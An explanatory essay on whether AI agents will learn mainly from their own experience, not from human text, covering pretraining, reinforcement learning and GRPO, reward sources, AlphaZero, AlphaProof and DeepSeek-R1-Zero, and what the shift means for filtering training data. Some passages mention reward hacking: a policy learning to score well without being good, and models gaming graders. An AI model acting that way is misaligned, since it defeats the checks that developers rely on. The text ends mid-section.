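# Learning from experience instead of human text: the evidence for the shift and what it means for safety measures on training data

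## What is learning from experience?

In artificial intelligence, learning from experience means improving by acting and observing the results, rather than by studying what people have already written. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have mostly learned from the large body of human text that their training starts with. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents, AI systems that take actions such as running code or operating a website, will come to learn mainly from their own interaction with the world.

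The prediction matters for safety because some safeguards control the text a model is trained on. For example, a developer who does not want a model to know how to culture a dangerous pathogen can remove the relevant documents before training. If agents come to learn mainly from their own actions, controlling the text may protect less, and how much less depends on how the training works.

### Pretraining on a fixed corpus

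A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Billions of numbers inside the function, called weights, determine these probabilities, and training a model means adjusting its weights.

The first stage, and historically by far the longest, is pretraining. The developer assembles a corpus, a fixed collection of mostly human-written text. A program then works through it and nudges the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Written out, pretraining minimises

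L(θ) = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the weights and xₜ for the token at position t. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half incurs a penalty of 0.69 for that token. At a probability of one in a hundred the penalty is 4.6. Nothing in the formula mentions truth or usefulness, but a model that has picked up some chemistry will predict the next line of a chemistry textbook better than one that hasn't, and abilities enter the weights this way.

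Researchers call the result of pretraining a base model, and everything done to it afterwards post-training. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, a medical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, puts the corpus for DeepSeek-V3 at 14.8 trillion tokens. A corpus is useful for safety because it is fixed. People choose what goes into it, and they can search it and remove material before the model trains on it.

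### The reinforcement learning loop

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from feedback on its actions, so nobody has to supply text for it to imitate. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects, and use the feedback to adapt their policy. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, and its actions are the tokens it generates.

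Some of those tokens form commands, for example to open a file or run a program. The environment, which is whatever the agent acts on, returns an observation, such as the file's contents or an error message. This exchange continues until the attempt ends and receives a numerical reward. One complete attempt, from prompt to reward, is called a rollout. Training then adjusts the model's weights to maximize the expected reward, averaged over the tasks and the attempts the model would make at them.

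The environment can be quite simple. In one of the best-documented cases, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a model on mathematics, coding and logic questions without tools. Each rollout consisted of one long answer, which a program then checked. An agent that spends hours in a code repository collects far more observations before it receives its reward. Silver and Sutton envision a stream of experience that lasts even longer, for months or years.

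### One training step on a coding task

Suppose a model must write a function that parses dates, and ten tests check whether the function works. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual training loop. The training program draws a task, the model generates a solution, and the tests run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The share of tests passed becomes the reward. The program then updates the model's weights and draws another task, repeating the loop thousands of times.

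The update itself needs a rule. A common choice is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the rule compares each attempt with the others in its group. The result of the comparison is the attempt's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, n is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. With four attempts at the date parser, the numbers might look like this (the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.36):

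| Attempt | Tests passed | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | +1.39 |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | +0.28 |
| 3 | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 0.0 | −1.39 |

The update makes attempts 1 and 2 more likely and attempts 3 and 4 less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Attempt 2 becomes more likely even though its code is broken, because the rule only compares each attempt with its group. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a clumsy line in the winning solution becomes more likely along with the good ones. These errors should mostly average out over many tasks.

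Two mechanisms keep the training process stable. A clipping term limits how much one update can gain from changing the probability of an attempt, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. Guo and colleagues replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast their model changed more than how far it changed in total. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts in all, and the run lasted 10,400 steps.

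If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the learning signal disappears. This happens when a task is far too easy or far too hard. But when the results are nearly uniform, the signal is stronger. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. With sixteen pass-or-fail attempts, a single success gets an advantage of +3.87, whereas each of eight successes gets +1. So the method strongly amplifies rare successes, but it needs at least one success in the group.

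Pretraining and RL are similar in that both change the same weights by raising or lowering the probability of particular tokens. Pretraining raises the probability of tokens from the corpus, whereas RL uses tokens from the model's own attempts, and the advantage determines whether each token's probability is pushed up or down and how strongly.

### Where the reward comes from

In the older approach to rewarding language models, people compare two answers and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its scores serve as rewards. Silver and Sutton object that raters judge an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. They argue that an agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue.

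In practice, even preference rewards may come only indirectly from people. For the reward model that scored helpfulness in DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues assembled 66,000 pairs of answers and had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair four times. They used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final RL stage. They found that longer use may lead to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce answers that score well without being good.

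A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches the key, the code passes its unit tests, or a proof checker accepts the proof. Nobody has to look at individual attempts, so this kind of reward is practical to use millions of times. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists "no reward hacking" among its advantages, but this depends heavily on the guide's assumption that the tests are well written. Epoch AI, a research institute, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build RL environments. They consistently named robustness against reward hacking as a key mark of quality, because models find ways to game graders. Guo and colleagues had reason to prefer fixed rules to a reward model for reasoning tasks, but fixed rules can also have flaws that models exploit.

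The reward can also measure consequences in the world. Silver and Sutton call this a grounded reward. Their examples include a health assistant whose reward depends on the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor whose reward depends on exam results. A person can also supply a grounded reward by reporting on the outcome, such as how a cake tasted, rather than judging whether the recipe looks promising. One commercial example is Cursor, which makes a coding assistant and described in March 2026 how it distils billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals.

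These kinds of reward overlap. A unit test measures what code does when it runs, which is a consequence, but someone decided beforehand what the code should do. The reactions of Cursor's users are both consequences of the assistant's work and human opinions of it.

### Changing the weights and adapting in context

All the learning described so far changes the model's weights. A model can also adapt without changing its weights by using its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. An agent that runs a command, gets an error, and succeeds with a different command has used experience without any training. A footnote in Silver and Sutton's essay allows adaptation by any means and gives weight updates and in-context adaptation as examples. Van Duijn and colleagues also see a growing role for learning at inference time (while the model is in use).

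What an agent learns in its context is lost when the context ends, unless the software around the model saves it, and it normally affects only the current task. A change to the model's weights persists and reaches everyone who uses the updated model.

It is also unclear how much models gain from practice that stays in the context. In Epoch AI's early experiments, models played a long strategic board game repeatedly, and their scores stayed roughly flat, well below those of an expert human. By the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, frontier models averaged above the median human player. This is a large improvement between generations of models, but it does not by itself show whether any one model now gets better with repetition.

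Developers tend to update a model's weights from real use in batches. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), on rewards for coding agents, describes current practice as largely offline, with developers extracting user feedback from old logs and using it in a later round of training. Cursor is much faster, producing a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) every five hours, but it still collects data and then retrains, rather than having the agent learn continuously as it works.

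### Where people can still enter

A training run with fully automatic rewards still has several openings for human knowledge, and for human control:

- The corpus under the base model. Guo and colleagues trained one version of their model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with RL alone after pretraining. It started from the DeepSeek-V3 base model, and therefore from those 14.8 trillion tokens.
- The tasks. Someone writes the problems, selects them, or writes the program that generates them.
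- The environments. Epoch AI describes an industry of start-ups that build these for the laboratories, with office work such as filing reports and manipulating spreadsheets as a growing line of business.
- The graders, which include answer keys, test suites and reward models.
- Worked demonstrations. R1-Zero had none, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the full DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues first collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.

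Silver and Sutton acknowledge that experience and human data are not exact opposites. They give the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience, though that experience includes people. However, filtering the pretraining corpus does not change the tasks, environments, graders or demonstrations.

### Three claims inside one prediction

The statement that agents will learn from experience can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

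The volume claim is that interaction will supply most training data and use most training compute. Silver and Sutton write that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data". The source claim is that most new ability will come from interaction rather than from human text. They also predict this, saying that agents will acquire superhuman capabilities by learning predominantly from experience.

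The independence claim is that agents will be able to do without human text. The essay makes a weaker claim, which allows for a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of autonomous learning. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, seems to be betting on independence. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes the company's approach as reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data. This is an investor's account of a plan, so it is good evidence of what the company intends but very little evidence that the plan will work.

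If independence held, volume and source would hold too, because the model would learn only from interaction. But volume and source can both hold without independence, and one can hold without the other. For example, a laboratory could spend most of its compute on RL and get only a more reliable version of what the base model could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is roughly what happened in the models they tested. Given enough attempts at each problem, the base models solved more problems than their RL-trained versions did.

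DeepSeek-R1-Zero appears to show the opposite combination. During RL, its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Guo and colleagues capped the length of each attempt, which implies that the whole run generated at most about 211 billion tokens, under 1.5% of the number in the pretraining corpus. So a small volume of experience accounted for most of the final score, though Yue and colleagues dispute whether it created the ability or brought out something already in the base model.

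The effectiveness of corpus filtering depends heavily on which claim is true. More RL compute need not weaken the filter much if abilities still come from text. The source claim is more troubling because a model could acquire a hazardous ability after the corpus has been filtered. Under full independence, there would be no pretraining corpus to filter.

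## What do Silver and Sutton claim, and on what grounds?

Silver and Sutton wrote their essay as a chapter for a book, *Designing an Intelligence*, and it contains no new experiments. They argue from the history of AI and from a few recent systems. The core of the argument has four steps:

1. Developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong agent in fields such as mathematics, coding and science. Any further growth in training data has to come from elsewhere, which supports the volume claim.
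2. Imitating people makes a system competent at many things, but imitation alone probably can't take it beyond what people know. No corpus contains a theorem that nobody has proved yet. This supports the source claim.
3. A developer can have a model write new training text, known as synthetic data, but an improving agent will soon outgrow any fixed procedure for producing it. This supports both claims, because it rules out the easiest alternative to experience.
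4. What remains is data from the agent's own interaction with its environment, which gets better as the agent does. This conclusion combines the volume and source claims.

None of these steps supports the independence claim. If developers have used up the useful text, their models have already been trained on it, and the argument doesn't require developers to start again without it. Silver and Sutton's main example, the theorem prover AlphaProof, began by learning from about a hundred thousand human proofs.

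They also offer little evidence for the first step. They write that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurement of the slowdown.

### Why earlier agents stayed in simulators

Reinforcement learning is decades old, so Silver and Sutton need to explain why it should take over now. In their account, agents first mastered problems that came with a simulator, such as backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft II. These problems were closed and had one precisely defined reward, such as winning the game. Real tasks are open-ended, and people usually want several hard-to-define things from them. The game-playing agents never progressed from simulated problems to real tasks.

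Language models then handled a wider range of tasks than those agents could, because human text contains examples of an enormous variety of tasks, so most of the field moved to human data. Silver and Sutton think the field gave up an agent's valuable ability to discover knowledge for itself, as AlphaZero did when it found new strategies for chess and Go. They want to combine this ability with the breadth of language models. But by their own account, that breadth came from human text, which is a reason to expect developers to keep using it.

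They predict that the new agents will differ from chatbots in four ways:

- They will learn over streams of experience that last months or years, instead of in short conversations from which little carries over. Such an agent could accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain.
- They will act in the world by running code, calling other software, or operating equipment such as a telescope or a robotic arm.
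- Their rewards will be grounded in the consequences of their actions.
- They will reason in ways that don't copy human thought. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for computation. They suggest that agents could also learn a world model, which predicts the effects of possible actions, and use it to plan.

Coding agents already use software tools and receive rewards based on test results. Learning from a stream of experience that lasts months is much further from current practice, because developers still update model weights in batches.

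An agent that maximises one fixed grounded reward, such as profit or step count, would not make a good general assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore propose using a neural network as the reward function and letting the user steer it. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, which the agent learns to earn. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network to match.

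Silver and Sutton think a little human data could guide a lot of autonomous learning, with people still setting the goals.

### Is human text running out?

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the standard reference on this, estimates the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate includes only text good enough for training and allows for training on the same text several times. The DeepSeek-V3 corpus of 14.8 trillion tokens is about 5% of that stock.

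Epoch AI gave an 80% chance that developers would be using the full stock of human text at some point between 2026 and 2032. The date depends on how much text developers use for each weight in a model. Roughly 20 tokens per weight makes the most efficient use of training compute, and Epoch AI expected the stock to last until about 2028 at that ratio. But many developers train smaller models on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3-70B at about ten times the efficient ratio. At five times that ratio, the stock would run out by 2027, and at a hundred times it would have run out by 2025.

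In 2022, the team forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They revised this after finding that carefully filtered web pages were at least as useful as curated books and papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. They also found that models could tolerate several passes over the same text, which raised it by another factor of two to five. Because the forecast changed this much in two years, it is best treated as a rough guide.

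Villalobos's work is still the usual starting point in 2026. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, and Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, both cite it when they write that compute is growing faster than the supply of text. Xu and colleagues say pretraining is "likely to enter" a shortage, so they don't treat it as a settled fact about today's models. Epoch AI's own later view, in *AI in 2030*, is fairly relaxed. It expects that synthetic data, images and video will make the challenge of finding enough data for the largest training runs surmountable.

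Others have made much stronger claims. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Elon Musk's claim that AI developers have exhausted all human data, along with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's phrase "peak data". OpenMined, which works on privacy technology, disagrees and points out that developers have relied mostly on the public web. A great deal of human text is private. Epoch AI left private messages out of its count because it expected that developers would be unable to use them at scale, since doing so would raise legal problems and the messages are held by rival companies.

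Silver and Sutton's first step could well be right, but none of these figures tests it directly. Their claim is about data that can still improve a strong agent, whereas Epoch AI counted all usable public text. A model that already does university mathematics may gain nothing from another trillion tokens of ordinary web pages, in which case the useful data ran out long before the total did. But a few thousand new expert solutions might help it a lot.

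Even if developers run out of new text, their models will still train on all the text already in the corpus. The first step therefore gives no reason to think that filtering the corpus would stop mattering.

### What developers do when text is short

One option is to train on the same text more often, but the model may then memorise the text instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. Xu and colleagues studied this with small models and between 100 million and 400 million distinct tokens. They found that strong weight decay, a technique that keeps pulling the weights towards zero during training, helps a lot. It lowered the average penalty per token on unseen text from 3.88 to 3.42 for a model with 257 million weights and 100 million distinct tokens. Randomly hiding parts of the input helped further. With 200 million to 400 million distinct tokens, it helped about as much as having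 1.3 times as much text. The researchers also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones.

Developers can also reuse web pages they used to discard. Standard filters remove much of what a web crawl collects, and *RePro* (2025) presents a method for training a model to rewrite web text faithfully so that it becomes useful for pretraining. In its review of earlier work, *RePro* also warns that quality deteriorates quickly when each model trains on the previous model's output, which researchers have linked to the loss of rare knowledge.

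According to Roberts and colleagues, synthetic rewrites are now a standard part of pretraining corpora. A model turns a human document into, for example, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. The original document still supplies most of the content, so rewriting extends human text more than it replaces it.

Roberts and colleagues also tested whether the rewriting model limits the model that learns from it, which bears on Silver and Sutton's third step. In one experiment, they trained a new model with about a tenth of the compute used to train the rewriter, and rewrites made up 32% of its training tokens. The new model predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, but slightly worse on average.

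In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues did not use a stronger rewriter. They trained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of human text, then trained a model of the same size as the rewriter on a mixture of that text and the rewrites. At every size they tried, up to 3 billion weights, the mixture beat the best result from the human text alone. So a model can learn more from a text and its rewrites than from repeated training on the text alone.

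This counts against a simple version of the third step, in which a model can never do better than the system that wrote its data. But predicting web text well falls far short of discovering something no person knows. Some of the benefit also came indirectly from human knowledge. For mathematics and code, the best mixture at larger budgets consisted entirely of rewrites, probably because the rewriter had trained on better mathematics and code than the new model's corpus contained.

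Sutton has since criticised synthetic data more strongly, calling it "a big mistake" in an interview with the investment firm Sequoia (*Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). Javed, his former student and now business partner, argues that people still have to decide what good synthetic data looks like. He asks who would generate the data if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday. To use synthetic data to train a drone that navigates by echo like a bat, somebody would first need to understand echolocation well enough to simulate it, whereas a drone that learns from its own flights would not need that expert.

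Their deeper reason is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. Every agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Any simulator is also much simpler than the world, so it will be wrong in ways that matter.

Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that self-driving car companies have trained successfully in simulation before adapting their systems to real roads. Javed replied that this took large teams of engineers, who had to fix the simulator whenever it failed to match reality. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

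This argument is good when applied to robots and to anything that depends on what other people are thinking, but weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can apply the exact rules. Javed also assumes that only people can design the data, which is a less safe assumption as AI systems do more of the engineering.

### Can imitation go beyond its source?

Silver and Sutton's second step concerns only imitation "in isolation". A model trained on the work of millions of people can contain more knowledge than any one of them has, and it can combine ideas from fields whose experts never talk to each other. But imitation alone gives it no way to check which of its new combinations are true.

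An automatic check supplies this. Suppose a model that has only learned from human text solves a certain problem in 2% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

A check lets the developer pick out the right answer from nearly 200 wrong ones and train the model to produce it more often. The model could produce the candidate answers because it had learned to imitate text, and the check made it possible to go beyond the typical quality of that text. This works only if the model produces at least one correct attempt.

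Silver and Sutton would count this as learning from experience, since the model acts and the environment responds. So the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because few people claim that imitation without feedback will produce new science. It is harder to say how much of the resulting ability comes from the text and how much from the feedback.

Sutton also emphasizes evaluation. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he argued in June 2026 that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own output, and so can't make real discoveries. This objection is much weaker where a proof checker or a test suite evaluates the output, but it remains serious where nothing does. A passage that the programmer Willison (2026) posted in April, tagged with the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, attributes the dramatic progress in coding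 partly to unit tests, which give a clear yes or no, whereas writing is much harder to judge.

An experiment may be the only reliable way to check an answer about the physical world. Silver and Sutton illustrate this with the history of physics. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and an agent trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have explained it in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved on from each view by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles.

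The example supports the source claim, because the new knowledge came from observation. It doesn't support the independence claim, because the physicists who went beyond Newton had studied him first. Javed similarly says that Einstein and others like him learned the existing knowledge before they built new abstractions from their own experience.

### Two companies built on experience

Silver and Sutton have each started a company since writing the essay, with different aims. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, describes the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, and could even rediscover language.

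Sovereign AI (2026), the British government's investor in the company, describes an ambition to learn beyond the limits of human-generated data. This is a weaker claim, because a system can start from human data and then go beyond it. Even Sequoia's description, in which the agent learns "in a world built to teach it", implies a role for people, because someone has to build that world and decide what it teaches.

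In *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, a report for Fortune, Kahn (2026) writes that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. He calls it Europe's largest seed round ever. Four of the six new cofounders are former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's. The funding is evidence that investors believe in Silver and his team, but not that an agent can learn language or science without human text.

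Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in 2026, after leaving John Carmack's company Keen Technologies. They mainly object that language models' weights stop changing once people start using them. Javed grants that Cursor's regular updates are a form of continual learning, but he considers them inefficient because each one pools data from thousands of users. He wants users to be able to teach their own copies of a model something specific.

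The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on one new example can damage what it knew before. Sutton thinks two techniques can solve this. The first gives every weight its own step size, which controls how far that weight moves in response to new data. The network learns these step sizes too, so that most weights barely move and old knowledge survives. The second, continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random weights during training. A network ordinarily starts with random weights and gradually loses this variety as it trains. The new units supply more of it, which the network can use to build concepts.

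Javed says that using these ideas would require training a new foundation model from scratch with the new algorithms, and he expects results to get worse before they get better. Oak Lab's long-term target is an agent with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, which Javed calls impossible with current technology.

Sutton also seems to have become more pessimistic about the available tools. In the 2025 essay, he and Silver wrote that existing technology, with appropriately chosen algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation. In 2026, The Decoder quoted him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. He also told Sequoia that, outside domains with known rules such as games and mathematics, researchers can't yet build systems that learn a model of the world and plan with it. Javed narrowed this claim to models whose abstractions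 the agent discovered for itself. On either version, an important part of the essay's fourth prediction still depends on a research breakthrough.

The big world hypothesis raises a difficulty for Ineffable too. If every simulator captures only a tiny part of reality, an agent that learns only in a purpose-built world will miss most of what there is to know. Silver could reply that a rich enough world would teach general skills, which the agent could then apply and update elsewhere. Neither company has yet shown which view is right.

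### The case for starting with text

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put the opposing case in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He has a practical objection to using animals as a model for AI. An animal starts life with everything evolution has built into it, so it doesn't learn from experience alone, even if it seems to. AI developers can't rerun evolution, so they train on human text instead. StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast* quotes him as saying that the results are "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals.

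thezvi summarises a good objection from Patel in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Evolution must pass everything on through about 3 gigabytes of DNA, which leaves little room for facts, so animals may mostly inherit a good way of learning. If so, text pretraining is a poor substitute for evolution, and a better learning algorithm might make pretraining unnecessary. Karpathy agreed that DNA contains learning algorithms, but replied that the aim is to build something useful, and that developers know how to build "ghosts", his term for models trained to imitate human text.

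He also argues that an agent learns little from each attempt. He compares reinforcement learning to "sucking supervision through a straw", because minutes of work can end in a single reward that training then spreads over the whole attempt. A pass-or-fail reward for a 10,000-token attempt carries at most one bit of information, while pretraining on a text of that length gives the model 10,000 separate corrections.

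Computer use illustrates what pretraining contributes. ishankhire (2026) explains in *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* that a model can operate a computer by writing commands, such as a click at certain coordinates, which a program carries out. Developers first train the model on recordings of people doing tasks and then use RL with automatic checks. By that point, the model already has some idea of what the things on the screen mean. An agent without this knowledge would click more or less at random and almost never complete a booking or file a report. Since a group of attempts that all fail gives no learning signal, the agent might never start learning. Easier tasks and partial rewards could help, but somebody would have to design them.

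Sutton and Javed don't really dispute the value of starting with prior knowledge. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and that future robots will probably begin as copies of earlier ones. So the Oak Lab founders' view on starting from human text is closer to Karpathy's than to the plan that Sequoia describes for Ineffable.

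## How much human input does learning from experience still need?

Common examples of learning without people are AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, AlphaProof, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the Absolute Zero Reasoner. All five learned a great deal from their own attempts, and each did without some kind of human input that similar systems had relied on. Only the two game-playing programs, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, used no human text at all, which the independence claim requires.

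### Board games without human games

The original AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly by imitating expert players. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days of training it beat the original by 100 games to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

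*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaZero's neural network starts with random weights. It takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore possible continuations, concentrating on the more promising ones. The search produces new move probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's own because they account for what could happen next.

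When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then minimises

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

where a runs over the possible moves, θ stands for the weights and c is a constant. The first term improves the prediction of the result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The second term has almost the same form as the penalty in pretraining, except that the network imitates its own search instead of imitating people.

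AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It won 90 of 100 shogi games against the champion program Elmo, and 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. It also discovered the 12 most popular human chess openings on its own.

AlphaZero is strong evidence that a system can reach superhuman skill without human examples. But the rules gave it much more than the legal moves. They also determined who had won and which position would follow any move, so its search could examine 80,000 chess positions a second without playing the moves in a real game. And because every game starts from the same position, nobody had to write problems for AlphaZero to practice on.

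People also put some knowledge of the game into the design. Go positions remain equivalent when the board is rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero's designers used this to turn each position into eight training examples. Silver and colleagues did not do this for AlphaZero, because chess and shogi lack the symmetry. They still trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of the three games.

Another advantage of games is that learning can start from random play. Two players who choose legal moves at random will eventually finish a game, and the network can learn from the result. Random text is far less useful, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance of randomly producing a particular ten-token command is about 1 in 10⁴⁷. A system that acts by writing text needs a better starting point, and AlphaProof, R1-Zero and the Absolute Zero Reasoner all got theirs from human text.

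### Proofs that start from human problems

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's method to mathematics. AlphaProof is built around Lean, a system for writing proofs that a computer can check. The agent proposes a tactic, a short command that advances the proof by a step, and Lean returns either the new state of the proof or an error. The agent loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score better.

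Before any of this, the researchers pretrained a network with 3 billion weights on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, going over the material roughly 50 times. They call the understanding it gained there "an essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller stock of formal proofs. They then fine-tuned the network on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, a library that mathematicians write together. (Silver and Sutton's figure of a hundred thousand counts whole proofs, which may explain why it is smaller.)

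The researchers had removed all Lean code from the pretraining corpus to keep out proofs of their test problems. The network therefore learned Lean afterwards, from only about 5 million tokens of human-written tactics. Removing Lean from the corpus did not stop the network from learning it in a later stage, although that stage also used human text.

Mathematics has no single starting position as chess does, so people had to supply AlphaProof with problems. Hubert and colleagues collected about 1 million of them in ordinary language and had a second model translate them into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. To train the translator, experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand. The translator got only 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems right at the first attempt. But a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to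 prove or disprove, so the mistranslations were also useful for practice.

AlphaProof's main RL phase took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), compared with about 10 for the fine-tuning on human proofs. Translating the problems took about 100,000. By the end of training, AlphaProof had proved or disproved all but a fraction of the statements. Each training batch was 90% AlphaProof's own verified proofs and disproofs and 10% data from Mathlib, so human proofs remained part of the training data throughout.

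For very hard problems, AlphaProof does extra training on that specific problem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases and generalisations, for AlphaProof to train on. The language model follows examples from a curated set of 791 problems paired with variants. With 500 TPU-days per problem, this method solved 58.3% of 258 past International Mathematical Olympiad problems. With two minutes of search on one TPU and no extra training, AlphaProof solved 33.2% of them.

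At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, taking two to three days on each. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was in the silver-medal range. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand, although the automatic translator also succeeded on the three that AlphaProof solved.

AlphaProof supports the source claim quite well, because its results on unseen problems kept improving as it learned from its own proofs. It offers little support for the independence claim. The researchers also point out that competition problems use a fixed library of known concepts, while research mathematics requires people to invent new ones.

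### Reasoning without worked solutions

DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 77.9% on a mathematics competition without training on any worked solutions after pretraining. When Guo and colleagues combined several of its answers to each question, the score rose to 86.7%, well above that of the average human competitor. During training, the model also began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, though nobody had explicitly taught it to.

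The training run described by Guo and colleagues still depended on people for the questions, answer keys and test cases. It went through its questions only about 1.6 times, so a long run needs a large supply of them. The researchers conclude that the keys to unlocking a pretrained model's potential are hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. That potential came from the pretraining corpus, which surely included many examples of people checking their work.

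Comparing R1-Zero with the full DeepSeek-R1 gives some idea of what human examples add. R1 had readable demonstrations, further fine-tuning and preference rewards, but scored only slightly higher on the same competition, at 79.8%. An intermediate version trained on the first batch of demonstrations did worse than R1-Zero, scoring 59.0%, which the researchers attribute to the small size of the batch. The gap was much larger on a test of following instructions, where R1 scored 83.3% and R1-Zero 46.6%.

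So the extra human input made the model much more useful to other people but improved its competition mathematics only slightly. For tasks without a reliable automatic check, such as writing, Guo and colleagues had people help create the training examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

### A model that sets its own tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to remove the human-written questions as well. In their Absolute Zero Reasoner, a single language model alternates between inventing tasks and solving them. Each task involves a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The model gets part of this and has to work out the rest, for example by predicting the output or finding an input that would produce it. Python runs the code to check whether the task is valid and whether the answer is right.

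The model also needs a reason to invent useful tasks. If s is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the reward for proposing it is

r = 1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1
r = 0, if s is exactly 0 or 1

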